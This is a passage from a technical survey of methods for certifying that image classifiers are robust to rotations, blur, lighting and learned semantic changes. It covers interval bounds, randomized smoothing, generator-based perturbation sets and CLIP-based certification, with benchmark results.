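| Transformation | Intervals for each operation | Linear bounds for each operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Yang and colleagues nevertheless chose intervals for each operation because they are quick to compute. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) calculates the interpolation weights once for each small piece of Θ and reuses them for every image, since the weights depend only on the transformation and the image size. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV skips those. These savings make it practical to split Θ very finely and to include the certificate in training. At each training step, the network receives a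 randomly transformed image together with intervals for a small range of parameters around it.

With networks trained in this way, FGV certified 94.2% of the 10,000 MNIST test images for rotations of up to 30°, in less than half a millisecond per image. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, certified accuracy was 63.2% and ordinary accuracy was 80.5%. The network that Yang and colleagues certified with DeepG had almost the same certified accuracy, 65% on 100 images, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.2%.

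The training also worked for a network that steers a car from camera images. Its average error was 5.36°, and its provable worst-case error over all image rotations of up to 2° averaged 8.05°. Without this training, the proof could rule out almost no steering angles.

FGV performs much worse on networks without such training. For the DeepG network on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, Cohen and colleagues could not raise its certified accuracy above 23%, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree and 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% with pieces of 1°. The difference in piece size is expected, because halving a piece's width roughly halves the interval for a smooth pixel but cuts the error of a well-fitted line to about a quarter. The plateau at 23% is harder to explain, because the intervals should eventually shrink to single points. Rounding is one possible cause,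 since such tiny changes of angle are close to the limit of precision of 32-bit numbers.

TinyImageNet is the largest classification dataset with deterministic results of this kind. The table compares the seven-layer network that Yang and colleagues trained for FGV with a network from the 2024 verification competition. The competition network had no geometric training and correctly classified 59 of 100 unaltered test images.

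| Transformation | Network trained for FGV: accuracy and certified accuracy | Competition network: best certified accuracy with FGV | Competition network: Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5° | 26.0%, 13.1% | 10% | 18%, 3.73 s per image |
| Scaling up to 2% | 26.1%, 15.2% | 35% | 36%, 4.34 s per image |
| Shearing up to 2% | 27.3%, 18.7% | 47% | 48%, 3.16 s per image |

Super-DeepG has a clear advantage only for rotation. A 2% change of scale moves the edge of a 64 × 64 image by about two thirds of a pixel, while a 5° rotation moves it by nearly three pixels. Super-DeepG split the range of rotation angles into pieces of 0.02°, whereas FGV ran out of memory when the pieces became small enough to help.

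### Searching over the parameters

With only one or two parameters, a verifier can skip σ and study the margin directly as a function of θ. This avoids the convex hull, because the network is run only on real transformed images. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with a method called GeoRobust. GeoRobust runs the network at the centre of Θ, divides the box into thirds, runs the network at the new centres and keeps dividing the parts most likely to contain the smallest margin. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on architectures that are too large for linear relaxations.

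GeoRobust also reports a lower bound on the smallest margin. A valid bound requires a Lipschitz constant for the margin as a function of θ, and nobody can compute a tight one for a large network, so GeoRobust instead uses the steepest slope measured between two tested points. A narrow dip between those points could be steeper, so the bound can be wrong. GeoRobust will find the worst transformation if it runs for long enough, but if it stops early, its result is an estimate rather than a certificate.

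GeoRobust has been accurate as an estimate where Wang and colleagues could check it. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, it counted 74.8% of images as robust, the same as an exhaustive search over a fine grid. The team then tested 18 ImageNet classifiers against combined rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. The best, a large vision transformer called BEiT, classified 85.6% of the unaltered images correctly. It stayed correct on 65.6% under the worst transformation the search found, and GeoRobust's lower bound was positive for 58.2%. Another transformer, Swin, stayed correct on 34.6%, and the lower bound was positive for 13.2%, so the method left more than a fifth of the images undecided.

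In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) also estimate how fast the margin can change, but they state conditions under which their result is provably sound. Outside those conditions it could be wrong, although they found no incorrect result on a large set of benchmarks. They applied the method to ImageNet networks as large as ResNet152 and to video classifiers.

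### When enumeration is enough

If the adversary can produce only finitely many images, testing them all is sound and complete, and requires no bounds. Kexin Pei and colleagues took this approach in 2017. A rotation produces finitely many images if it copies the nearest pixel instead of blending four, because the image then changes only when a source point crosses the border between two pixels. For a 28 × 28 picture and angles from −30° to 30°, there are roughly 11,000 such crossings, so a computer could test every possible image in seconds.

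With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so the set is infinite and a grid like that of Engstrom and colleagues only samples it. Rounding the result to 256 brightness levels would make the set finite again, but with far more images, and the proof would hold only if the deployed system rounded in exactly the same way.

### How cost grows with the number of parameters

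All these methods need much more computation when the adversary can combine several transformations. If each parameter's range must be split into k pieces, d parameters need k^d pieces. Super-DeepG's correction step has the same problem inside each piece, where the 250 midpoints for one parameter become 62,500 for two and nearly four billion for four. Fitting the lines is less of a problem, because the best linear function for d parameters touches d + 1 of the samples, and ten samples give only 252 combinations even for four parameters.

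GeoRobust can divide each parameter's range into thirds up to a chosen depth. At depth 5, it tests the network at most 243 times for one parameter and about 3.5 billion times for four. Wang and colleagues report that the average time per ImageNet image rose only from 2.4 to 4.5 seconds between one and four parameters, but GeoRobust also stops after a limited number of iterations or tests. Zhang and colleagues turn several parameters into one with a space-filling curve, a single line that winds through the whole of Θ. This simplifies the search, but the worst-case number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, because the line must be much longer to cover a box with more dimensions equally finely.

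Published experiments use smaller ranges as the number of parameters grows. For their MNIST networks, Yang and colleagues consider rotations of up to 30° when rotation is the only change, but only 5° when scaling, contrast and brightness also vary, and 2° when shearing is added. On CIFAR-10, the largest rotation falls from 10° to 1°. Even so, FGV took 2.7 seconds per image for the four combined changes, against 0.5 seconds for rotation alone, and certified accuracy fell from 63.2% to 42.3%. Durand and colleagues derive their formula for all six numbers that describe a camera's position and direction, but they vary only one at a time in their benchmark tests.

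The number of parameters matters less when a pixel's value depends on them in a simple way, as with brightness and contrast before clipping. Some transformations with many parameters still have a conjugate that is easy to compute.

### Blur kernels

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The list of weights is the blur kernel, and it is the same for every pixel. If S_k x is the image shifted by k whole pixels and w_k is the weight for that shift, the blurred image is the sum of w_k·S_k x. This is linear in the weights. If the adversary may choose any non-negative weights that add up to 1, the constraint set is the convex hull of the shifted images, and

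σ(ν) = max over k of νᵀS_k x.

A 5 × 5 kernel has 25 weights, and computing its exact conjugate takes only 25 passes over the image. To limit the adversary to mild blur, we can require at least 60% of the weight to stay on the unshifted image. σ(ν) is then 0.6·νᵀx plus 0.4 times the maximum above, by the rules for sums and scaling.

Bilinear interpolation makes every translation a blur of this kind. A shift of 0.3 pixels gives each pixel 70% of its own value and 30% of its neighbour's. The set of all translations by up to two pixels each way therefore has the same convex hull, and the same conjugate, as the 25 whole-pixel shifts, so computing σ requires no sampling or Lipschitz constant. But a dual bound over this whole set also covers an even average of all 25 shifts, which can blur a digit beyond recognition, so splitting the set is still necessary. If a piece covers fractional shifts between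 the same whole pixels, the interpolation weights are linear in the horizontal shift and in the vertical shift separately. The largest νᵀz then occurs at one of the piece's four corners, and four passes give the exact conjugate.

Gaussian blur, the usual model of an unfocused lens, has one parameter, the width of the kernel. The kernel's weights are not linear in the width, so the blurred images form a curve inside the hull, as rotated images do. Yang and colleagues note that their training method would work for Gaussian blur, since it needs only an interval for each pixel.

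### Smooth deformation fields

A deformation field gives each pixel its own source point, which can model a crumpled page or uneven handwriting. With a horizontal and a vertical displacement per pixel, a 28 × 28 image has 1,568 parameters, far too many to split the parameter space into small regions.

If the displacements are independent and each is at most δ, the conjugate is simple. Each pixel in a grey image can take any value between the darkest and brightest points within δ of it, regardless of the other pixels. The constraint set is then exactly the box of separate pixel ranges that was so loose for translations, and this adversary really can make the white dot disappear or appear several times.

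To exclude such changes, one can require neighbouring displacements to differ by at most γ. With γ = 0, all pixels move together and the field is a translation. Take three pixels in a row with the values (0, 1, 0), on a black background, and let each source point move sideways by up to half a pixel. For ν = (1, 1, 1), the conjugate is the largest possible total brightness:

| Limit on the difference between neighbours | Largest total brightness |
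|---|---|
| γ = 0 (translation) | 1 |
| γ = 0.2 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 2 |

With γ = 0.2, the adversary reaches 1.4 by keeping the middle source point fixed and moving each of the outer two 0.2 towards it.

For a whole image, we can bound each pixel by linear functions of its own two displacements. The limits on neighbouring displacements are also linear, so bounding σ becomes a linear program, as it does for any polytope given by its sides. But the method needs many values of σ, and each now requires solving a program with 1,568 unknowns instead of evaluating a short formula.

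## Smoothing over the parameters of a transformation

Randomised smoothing avoids both the conjugate and the bounds on hidden layers. It certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote of the original classifier's predictions on many random versions of the input. Researchers first randomised the pixels, which gives certificates for ℓ2 balls. If they randomise a rotation angle or a shift instead, much the same proof certifies a range of angles or shifts.

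### Noise on the pixels

The standard certificate comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It uses independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ on every pixel value. If the base classifier returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 norm is below

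R = (τ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof is easiest with two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A. A change d moves the centre of the noise from x to x + d. We know only that the base classifier returns the top class with probability p_A before the move, so we look for the classifier for which this probability would fall the most. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, this is a linear classifier with a boundary perpendicular to d. After the move, it returns the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖₂/τ), which stays above one half as long as ‖d‖₂ is less than τΦ⁻¹(p_A).

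The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of full-size ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At the time, they knew of no other certified defence that was feasible on ImageNet.

### From pixels to angles

Suppose the adversary rotates an image by γ, and the smoothed classifier then rotates it by a random angle β, drawn from a Gaussian centred on 0. If the two rotations equal a single rotation by γ + β, the base classifier receives the original image rotated by angles from the same Gaussian, now centred on γ. The adversary has only shifted the mean, so the same proof gives the same R, measured in degrees. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proves this for every transformation whose parameters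 add when it is applied twice. With several parameters, R bounds the ℓ2 norm of the adversary's parameter vector.

With a noise standard deviation of 10°, a top-class probability of 0.9 and a runner-up probability of 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The certified angle is 5° × 2.56, or about 12.8°. The worst possible base classifier is right only at angles below 12.8°. If an adversary rotates the image by 12.8°, that classifier is wrong on half of the noisy samples.

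This calculation contains no linear function of the pixels, so it doesn't need the conjugate of the image set. The convex hull doesn't limit it either, because the base classifier runs only on images that a rotation can produce, and its answers on double exposures don't affect the certificate. In the example of the point on an arc, the classifier that accepts norms above 0.9 is correct at every angle, so p_A is 1 and the certified angle has no limit. A certificate based on the conjugate failed on this example until we split the arc.

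However, the base classifier must also do well at angles that the certificate does not cover. In the 10° example, a fifth of the random rotations are larger than 12.8° in one direction or the other.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use 100 samples to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on p_A that is valid with probability at least 99.9%. They set p_B to one minus that limit. If the base classifier returns the top class on 900 of 1,000 random rotations, the lower limit is about 0.87, and the certified angle falls from 12.8° to about 11°. Even when every sample agrees, the largest angle that can be certified with noise of 10° is 15.0° from 100 samples, 24.6° from 1,000 and 38.1° from 100,000.

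### Which transformations compose

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic et al., 2021) calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. The definition also requires the new parameter to depend smoothly on the old ones. Brightness changes are resolvable, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 to every pixel is the same as adding 0.3.

Gaussian blur is resolvable too, because two successive blurs equal a single blur whose squared radius is the sum of theirs. Because an adversary can add blur but not remove it, TSS can use noise that is always positive. Exponential noise gave larger certified ranges than the alternatives. If its mean is m, an extra blur of squared radius a can multiply the probability of a wrong answer by at most e^(a/m). With m = 10, certifying every blur up to a = 36 requires a top-class probability above 98.6%.

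Contrast and brightness together are resolvable, but their parameters do not simply add. TSS adds b to each pixel and then multiplies by e^k. Doing this with (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂).

The adversary's contrast change k₁ rescales the brightness noise b₂. TSS first bounds how much the rescaling can lower the top-class probability and then applies the usual argument for a shift.

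All of this assumes that pixel values can leave the range from 0 to 1. If software clips them, a pixel of 0.9 that is brightened and then darkened by 0.3 ends at 0.7 instead of returning to 0.9, so brightness changes no longer compose. Li, Rimanic and colleagues certify brightness and contrast without clipping, so their results do not directly cover images that a camera or file format has clipped.

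### Interpolation error

Rotation fails the test because bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels each time it is applied. Rotating a picture by 15° twice blurs it more than rotating it once by 30°. Fractional shifts have the same problem. If a white dot on a black row moves by half a pixel twice, its brightness spreads over three pixels as (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), whereas a single shift of one pixel gives (0, 1, 0). The ℓ2 distance between the two results is about 0.61, which is more than the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

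Fischer and colleagues handle the interpolation error with a second layer of smoothing. Let E be a bound on the ℓ2 distance between the image after two rotations and the image after the equivalent single one. For each random angle, they add pixel noise to the rotated image and check whether the answer is robust at radius E. If it is, the interpolation error cannot change the answer. If the bound E fails for a small share ρ of the random angles, they subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B.

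They offer three ways to deal with E, which give different guarantees:

- BaseSPT ignores the error. It is a fast defence without a certificate.
- DistSPT estimates E in advance from training images. Its guarantee is for a random image from the same source, and they show that the bound holds for at least 99% of such images.
- IndivSPT bounds E for the particular image it receives, which may already be rotated. It computes a range for every pixel of every original that could have produced that image.

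On CIFAR-10, DistSPT used E = 0.77 and correctly classified and certified 56% of test images, with a median certified angle of 25.4°. Each image required two million runs of the base classifier, on 10,000 noisy copies of each of 200 random rotations. On ImageNet, E rose to 1.20 and the share fell to 23%. Maximising the error over all the adversary's angles took too much computation, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error at ten random angles. The ImageNet guarantee is therefore weaker and holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

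IndivSPT was practical only for MNIST. With attacks of up to 10°, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 98% of the rotated digits, and for 76% of those, the unseen original could be proved to have the same classification. This took about 46 seconds per image.

For rotation, TSS adds noise to the pixels rather than the angle. It rotates the original image to a grid of angles and smooths over pixel noise at each one to certify an ℓ2 ball around each rotated image. If the smallest ball has a radius larger than M, the greatest distance from any rotated image to the nearest one on the grid, the balls cover the whole curve of rotated images and the certificate holds for every angle in the range.

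To bound M, TSS measures distances at many more angles between the grid points and adds a Lipschitz correction for the remaining gaps. This doesn't require running the network at the extra angles. For CIFAR-10, the calculation took less than two seconds with a grid of 556 angles and 200 points per interval. A finer grid makes M smaller, whereas the interpolation error in the method of Fischer and colleagues does not shrink when they sample more angles.

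The union of these balls is a tube around the curve that excludes most double exposures. But the base classifier must tolerate pixel noise, which lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet with rotations of up to 30°, noise of 0.25 gave 55.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 9.8% certified accuracy. Noise of 0.5 gave 46.2% and 30.4%, and noise of 1.0 gave 32.2% and 20.0%.

### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives the main results of Li, Rimanic and colleagues on 500 ImageNet test images. The last column gives the accuracy of an undefended network when an attacker searches for the worst transformation. This network classifies 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly.

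| Transformation | Smoothed classifier, unaltered images | Smoothed classifier, certified | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation up to 30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling up to 30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

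Smoothing is clearly worthwhile for brightness and blur. For scaling, the smoothed classifier kept only 36.4% accuracy under attack, less than the undefended network kept against the same attacks. Only the smoothed classifier has a proof of robustness, but someone who needs accuracy more than proof might reasonably choose the undefended network.

With 100,000 samples, no classifier can certify a radius of more than about 3.8 standard deviations of the noise. In the translation experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 20 pixels therefore limited the radius to about 76 pixels, and certified accuracy at 100 pixels was 0%. With a standard deviation of 30 pixels, the limit was about 114 pixels, and certified accuracy at 100 pixels rose to 50.0%.

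On small images, deterministic verifiers are competitive. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, TSS certified 70.6%, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG and 63.2% for the Fast Geometric Verifier, though the networks and test samples differed. At 30°, TSS certified 63.6%. On full-size ImageNet, the deterministic methods that Li, Rimanic and colleagues compared with TSS had no results for rotation or scaling. For translation, two of them certified 43.2%, compared with 50.0% for TSS.

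### Combining several transformations

Smoothing can handle several composable transformations without dividing their parameter space into a grid, since each random sample draws all the parameters at once. TSS gives a formula for blur, translation, brightness and contrast combined. It certified 32.8% of ImageNet images against all four together, with brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%, translations of up to 10 pixels and blur of squared radius up to 10.

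Other combinations need a new derivation each time. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these derivations with a numerical procedure for any composition of resolvable transformations. The procedure bounds how fast the top-class probability h can fall at each point as the adversary's parameters move away from zero. The certificate holds for all parameters along the path up to the point where h could reach one half.

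For a Gaussian shift, this gives the familiar result that each extra degree lowers Φ⁻¹(h) by at most 1/τ, so with τ = 10° it takes at least 12.8° to bring Φ⁻¹(h) from 1.28 down to 0. When no formula exists, the method draws random samples, calculates how strongly each one could affect the slope of h, and sorts them by that effect. The worst base classifier returns the top class on the samples with the largest effects, up to a total share of h. This calculation is needed only once per transformation, and each image then needs only the usual sampling.

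The next table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with 1,000 samples per image. The TSS figures come from Korzh and colleagues' own comparison.

| Transformation | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Contrast from 0.6 to 1.4, brightness up to 0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Translation up to 56 pixels each way | 49% | 28% |
| The same translation, brightness up to 0.2 | 46% | 2% |
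| Contrast from 0.8 to 1.2, translation up to 25 pixels each way | 9% | – |

The gap for translation alone is suspicious because both methods use the same formula for a Gaussian shift. It probably comes from the training or the sampling. With 100,000 samples, Li, Rimanic and colleagues had certified 50.0% over a larger range. The low figure in the last row comes instead from what Korzh and colleagues call over-smoothing, where so much combined noise often pushes the top-class probability below one half and makes a certificate impossible.

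Their method does not apply to transformations such as rotation, zoom blur and pixelation. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) approximates such transformations with a neural network that encodes the image and the parameters separately and adds the two codes. Extra noise inside this surrogate network makes it behave like a resolvable transformation. The certified radius shrinks by a factor that depends on how far the surrogate departs from simple addition. The proof is about the surrogate, so it applies to the real transformation only if the approximation error is small enough.

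More recent work has changed what the noise represents. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) averages predictions over generated views of radar images and reports much better robustness to attacks than pixel noise with the same number of samples. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) argue that transformation-specific certificates cover only changes fixed in advance, so they fit the noise to the variation among similar images.

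### The dispute over probabilistic guarantees

Yang and colleagues, who built the Fast Geometric Verifier, call smoothing analyses "inherently unsound" and warn that they may be inadequate for uses such as self-driving cars. They are right in the strict sense of soundness.

The defence is that the risk of a false certificate is explicit and easy to reduce. At the usual setting, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of having too large a radius, so 10,000 certificates would include at most ten such errors on average. Reducing the chance to one in a million lowers the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only from 3.81 to 3.64 standard deviations. The risk also doesn't add up over the grid of angles in TSS. If a certificate is false, at least one angle on the grid should have failed, and that angle had at most a 0.1% chance of passing. Deterministic verifiers can also be wrong,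 because of bugs and rounding, and nobody can quantify that risk.

This defence works for sampling error, but some of the methods make further assumptions, which are stronger reasons for doubt than the 0.1% itself. The ImageNet result of Fischer and colleagues does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst angle, and taking more samples would not change that. In General Lipschitz, the 0.1% covers only the estimate of the top-class probability, not the numerical error in the bound on its slope.

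Yang and colleagues also object that the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. This is a clear disadvantage, because a smoothed classifier has to run its base network many times for every prediction, even when nobody asks for a certificate, while a network with a deterministic certificate runs once per image. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 samples, but the classifier returned no prediction for 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, that share fell to 1%. An adversary can increase it by choosing a change near the edge of the certified range, where the top class may barely have a majority.

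Computing a certificate takes far longer, at 110 seconds per ImageNet image for pixel noise and roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds for TSS. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still identifies the thousands of network runs per input as the main computational bottleneck. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that the runs are independent, so more hardware can reduce the time. They also note that smoothing works with almost any network.

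Their main concern is that people may take a large certified angle as evidence that an image is genuine, when an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker who knows that no rotation below 12.8° will work can start searching above that angle.

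## Semantic changes without a formula

Every transformation so far has a formula that turns a few parameters into a changed image. Nobody has such a formula for snow settling on a road, a lamp moving across a room, a head turning or a face growing older. But a neural network can learn to produce these changes from examples, and the methods below use such a network to define the constraint set.

### Learning a set from pairs of images

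Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from pairs that consist of an image and a changed version of it. They train a generator g, a network that takes the original image x and a short list of numbers u, called a latent vector, and returns a changed image. The constraint set is everything the generator can produce from latent vectors in a norm ball:

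B(x) = { g(u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network takes both images of a pair and summarises the change as a latent vector with some random spread. The generator reconstructs the changed image from that vector and the original. A third network takes only the original and predicts where the latent vectors will fall, and a penalty keeps the encoder's output close to this prediction. After training, u = 0 corresponds to the centre of the prediction, and ε is the smallest radius that contains the encoder's vectors for all the pairs in a validation set. Wong and Kolter chose this rule because they preferred to make the adversary's set too large rather than too small.

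They propose two tests of a learned set:

- **Necessary subset.** For a real pair, the set around the original must contain an image within a small distance of the real changed image. One measures the distance by searching the latent ball for the best match.
- **Sufficient likelihood.** Random draws from the latent ball must produce images like the real changed one with high probability. This matters when the draws serve as extra training data.

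Wong and Kolter prove that an autoencoder of this kind passes both tests if its training objective gets close enough to its theoretical optimum. Neither test penalises a set for including images that don't belong in it. They show that the objective can't rule out such images either, because a generator can be accurate on average and still produce an arbitrarily bad image at one latent vector.

Their main experiment used twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 images at the highest severity, including four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. Software produces these corruptions, so the snow, frost and fog only approximate real weather. On test images, the best match in the learned set had a mean squared error of 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the match differed from the corrupted image by about 0.07 per value, more than twice the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

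The next table gives the accuracy of several CIFAR-10 networks. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search the latent ball. A ball of radius 3.9 contains the latent vectors of half the real corruptions, and a ball of radius 10.2 contains those of three quarters.

| Training | Unaltered images | The 12 corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
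|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random draws from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

As expected, training against the learned set gives the best results under attacks from that set. It also improves results on ordinary corrupted images, which is more informative because those images do not come from the generator.

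### Putting the generator in front of the classifier

With x fixed, g(u, x) is an ordinary network whose input is u. If we feed its output to the classifier, we get one longer network that turns a latent vector into class scores. The constraint set of the longer network is an ℓ2 ball around zero, whose conjugate is σ(ν) = ε‖ν‖₂. The dual bound therefore applies as it stands:

smallest margin ≥ −ε‖ν₁‖₂ − (sum of the H terms for the generator's layers and the classifier's layers).

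The input term is as simple as it was for pixel noise, however complicated the images are. The difficulty is now in the H terms, because the bounds have to pass through the generator before they reach the classifier.

Suppose that u is a single number between −1 and 1 and the generator brightens two pixels equally:

z₁ = 0.4 + 0.6·relu(u), z₂ = 0.1 + 0.6·relu(u).

The margin z₁ − z₂ is 0.3 for every u. But if the generator computes the two relu(u) terms in separate hidden units, the triangle relaxation allows one of them to be 0 while the other is 0.5. The certified margin then falls to 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, and the certificate fails. The classifier is linear and the weights on u cancel, so the whole loss comes from relaxing the generator's two ReLUs. Splitting the range at u = 0 would fix this example, but an image generator can have tens of thousands of such units.

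Wong and Kolter use smoothing instead of bounding the layers. They add Gaussian noise to u rather than to the pixels and take a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on the generated images, which gives a certified radius in latent space. With the largest noise they tried, 39.4% of CIFAR-10 test images were correct and certified at radius 3.9, and none at 10.2. A ball of radius 3.9 contains most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression, while snow, frost and fog lie mainly beyond radius 5 and are therefore largely outside the certified region.

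They also learned a set from real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Under the worst lighting in the full latent ball, accuracy was 27.1% after training on the photographs and 35.4% after adversarial training on the learned set. Some of the worst cases at that radius had shadows dark enough to hide objects, so the set may include images that nobody could label. With smoothing, 12.4% of pixels were correct and certified at a radius that contains half of the real lighting changes.

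Another limitation of these smoothing certificates is that they cover an adversary who alters the latent vector inside the system, but not strictly one who submits a changed photograph. The proof compares votes over g(u, x) with votes over g(u + d, x), where x is the original image and d is the adversary's latent change. A deployed system would receive the changed image g(d, x) and generate its noisy versions from that. For the two procedures to agree, changing the image by d and then by u would have to give the same result as changing it once by u + d, as two rotations ideally do, and nothing in the training enforces this.

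### Lines through latent space

Bounding the generator is much easier if u can move only along a straight line. A ReLU network maps a line segment to a chain of segments, with a bend wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. ExactLine (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computes this chain exactly, layer by layer, which avoids the convex hull and the double-exposed images it contains.

The chain can break into very many pieces inside a generator. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) therefore introduced ApproxLine, which replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes and keeps the rest exact. Interval arithmetic carries the boxes through later layers, so the result stays sound. ApproxLine also records each piece's share of the original line. If pieces covering 60% of the line are provably classified correctly, at least 60% of the generated images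 are classified correctly. This bound is deterministic, so it has no sampling error.

Mirman and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, with a generator of 74,128 neurons and a detector of 24,676 neurons for 40 facial attributes. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, they bounded the share of the line between the two on which the detector's output stays the same. The lower and upper bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average and took less than 30 seconds per pair to compute. The exact method often ran out of memory, and a convex relaxation proved nothing.

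They then turned a head by moving in a straight line from the latent vector of one photograph to that of its mirror image. Even with the worst of four generators, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line. Adding a moustache to another face left 30 attributes provably unchanged, including "bald" and "young". The detector's output for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Each demonstration used a single face, so the results show that the proofs are feasible but don't establish how robust such detectors usually are.

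The guarantee covers every image the generator produces on the line, whatever those images show. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object that moving along a line between two latent vectors may change the image in unintended ways. For example, a face may change gender as it turns, and the path from a picture to a copy rotated by 30° may pass through a copy rotated by 90°.

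The GCERT system retrains the generator to meet two requirements, independence and continuity. Independence means each semantic change has its own latent direction and doesn't affect other properties. To find these directions, GCERT measures how much each pixel changes when each latent number changes slightly, filters out weak responses as noise, and extracts perpendicular directions. Continuity means a small latent step makes a small but real change to the image. GCERT encourages this by shortening the path that the images trace as the latent vector moves along a line.

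A change of weather or hairstyle then becomes one segment, which a complete verifier can propagate through the generator and the classifier. For a fixed number of layers, the computation required grows polynomially with layer width instead of exponentially. For geometric changes, Yuan and colleagues report constraint sets about 60% tighter than the best earlier ones.

The verifier is complete only relative to the generator. If it finishes, it correctly decides whether the classifier keeps its answer on every generated image along the segment. Whether the segment contains all the ways of closing a person's eyes, and nothing else, depends on the two requirements. The definition of continuity uses a distance between the meanings of images that has no explicit formula, so that question remains a matter of judgement. Each segment also covers only one direction, so an adversary who adds both fog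 and dusk produces an image outside both segments.

### Directions named by text prompts

Training a generator takes many images of each change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) needs none, because it names the change in words. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and texts to points, called embeddings, on the same unit sphere. CLIP assigns an image with embedding z to the class c with the largest z·t_c, where t_c is the embedding of a prompt for that class, such as "a photo of a samosa".

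To make a dumpling more triangular, one takes the prompts "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits z into a part in this plane, of length r, and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part and leaves z⊥ alone:

z(φ) = r(cos φ·e₁ + sin φ·e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. This is an arc, like the rotated point in two dimensions, but the classifier is now linear in z. The margin between two classes along the arc is therefore simply

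m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

with constants that follow from the embeddings. Solving m(φ) = 0 for every pair of classes gives every angle at which the answer could change. These angles divide the arc into intervals with one answer each, and no relaxation is needed.

For example, if A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1, the margin is 0.4 at φ = 0 and falls to zero at φ = 48.4°. In one of the paper's examples, the model classified a photograph of gyoza as "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to the triangular prompt, then as "samosa".

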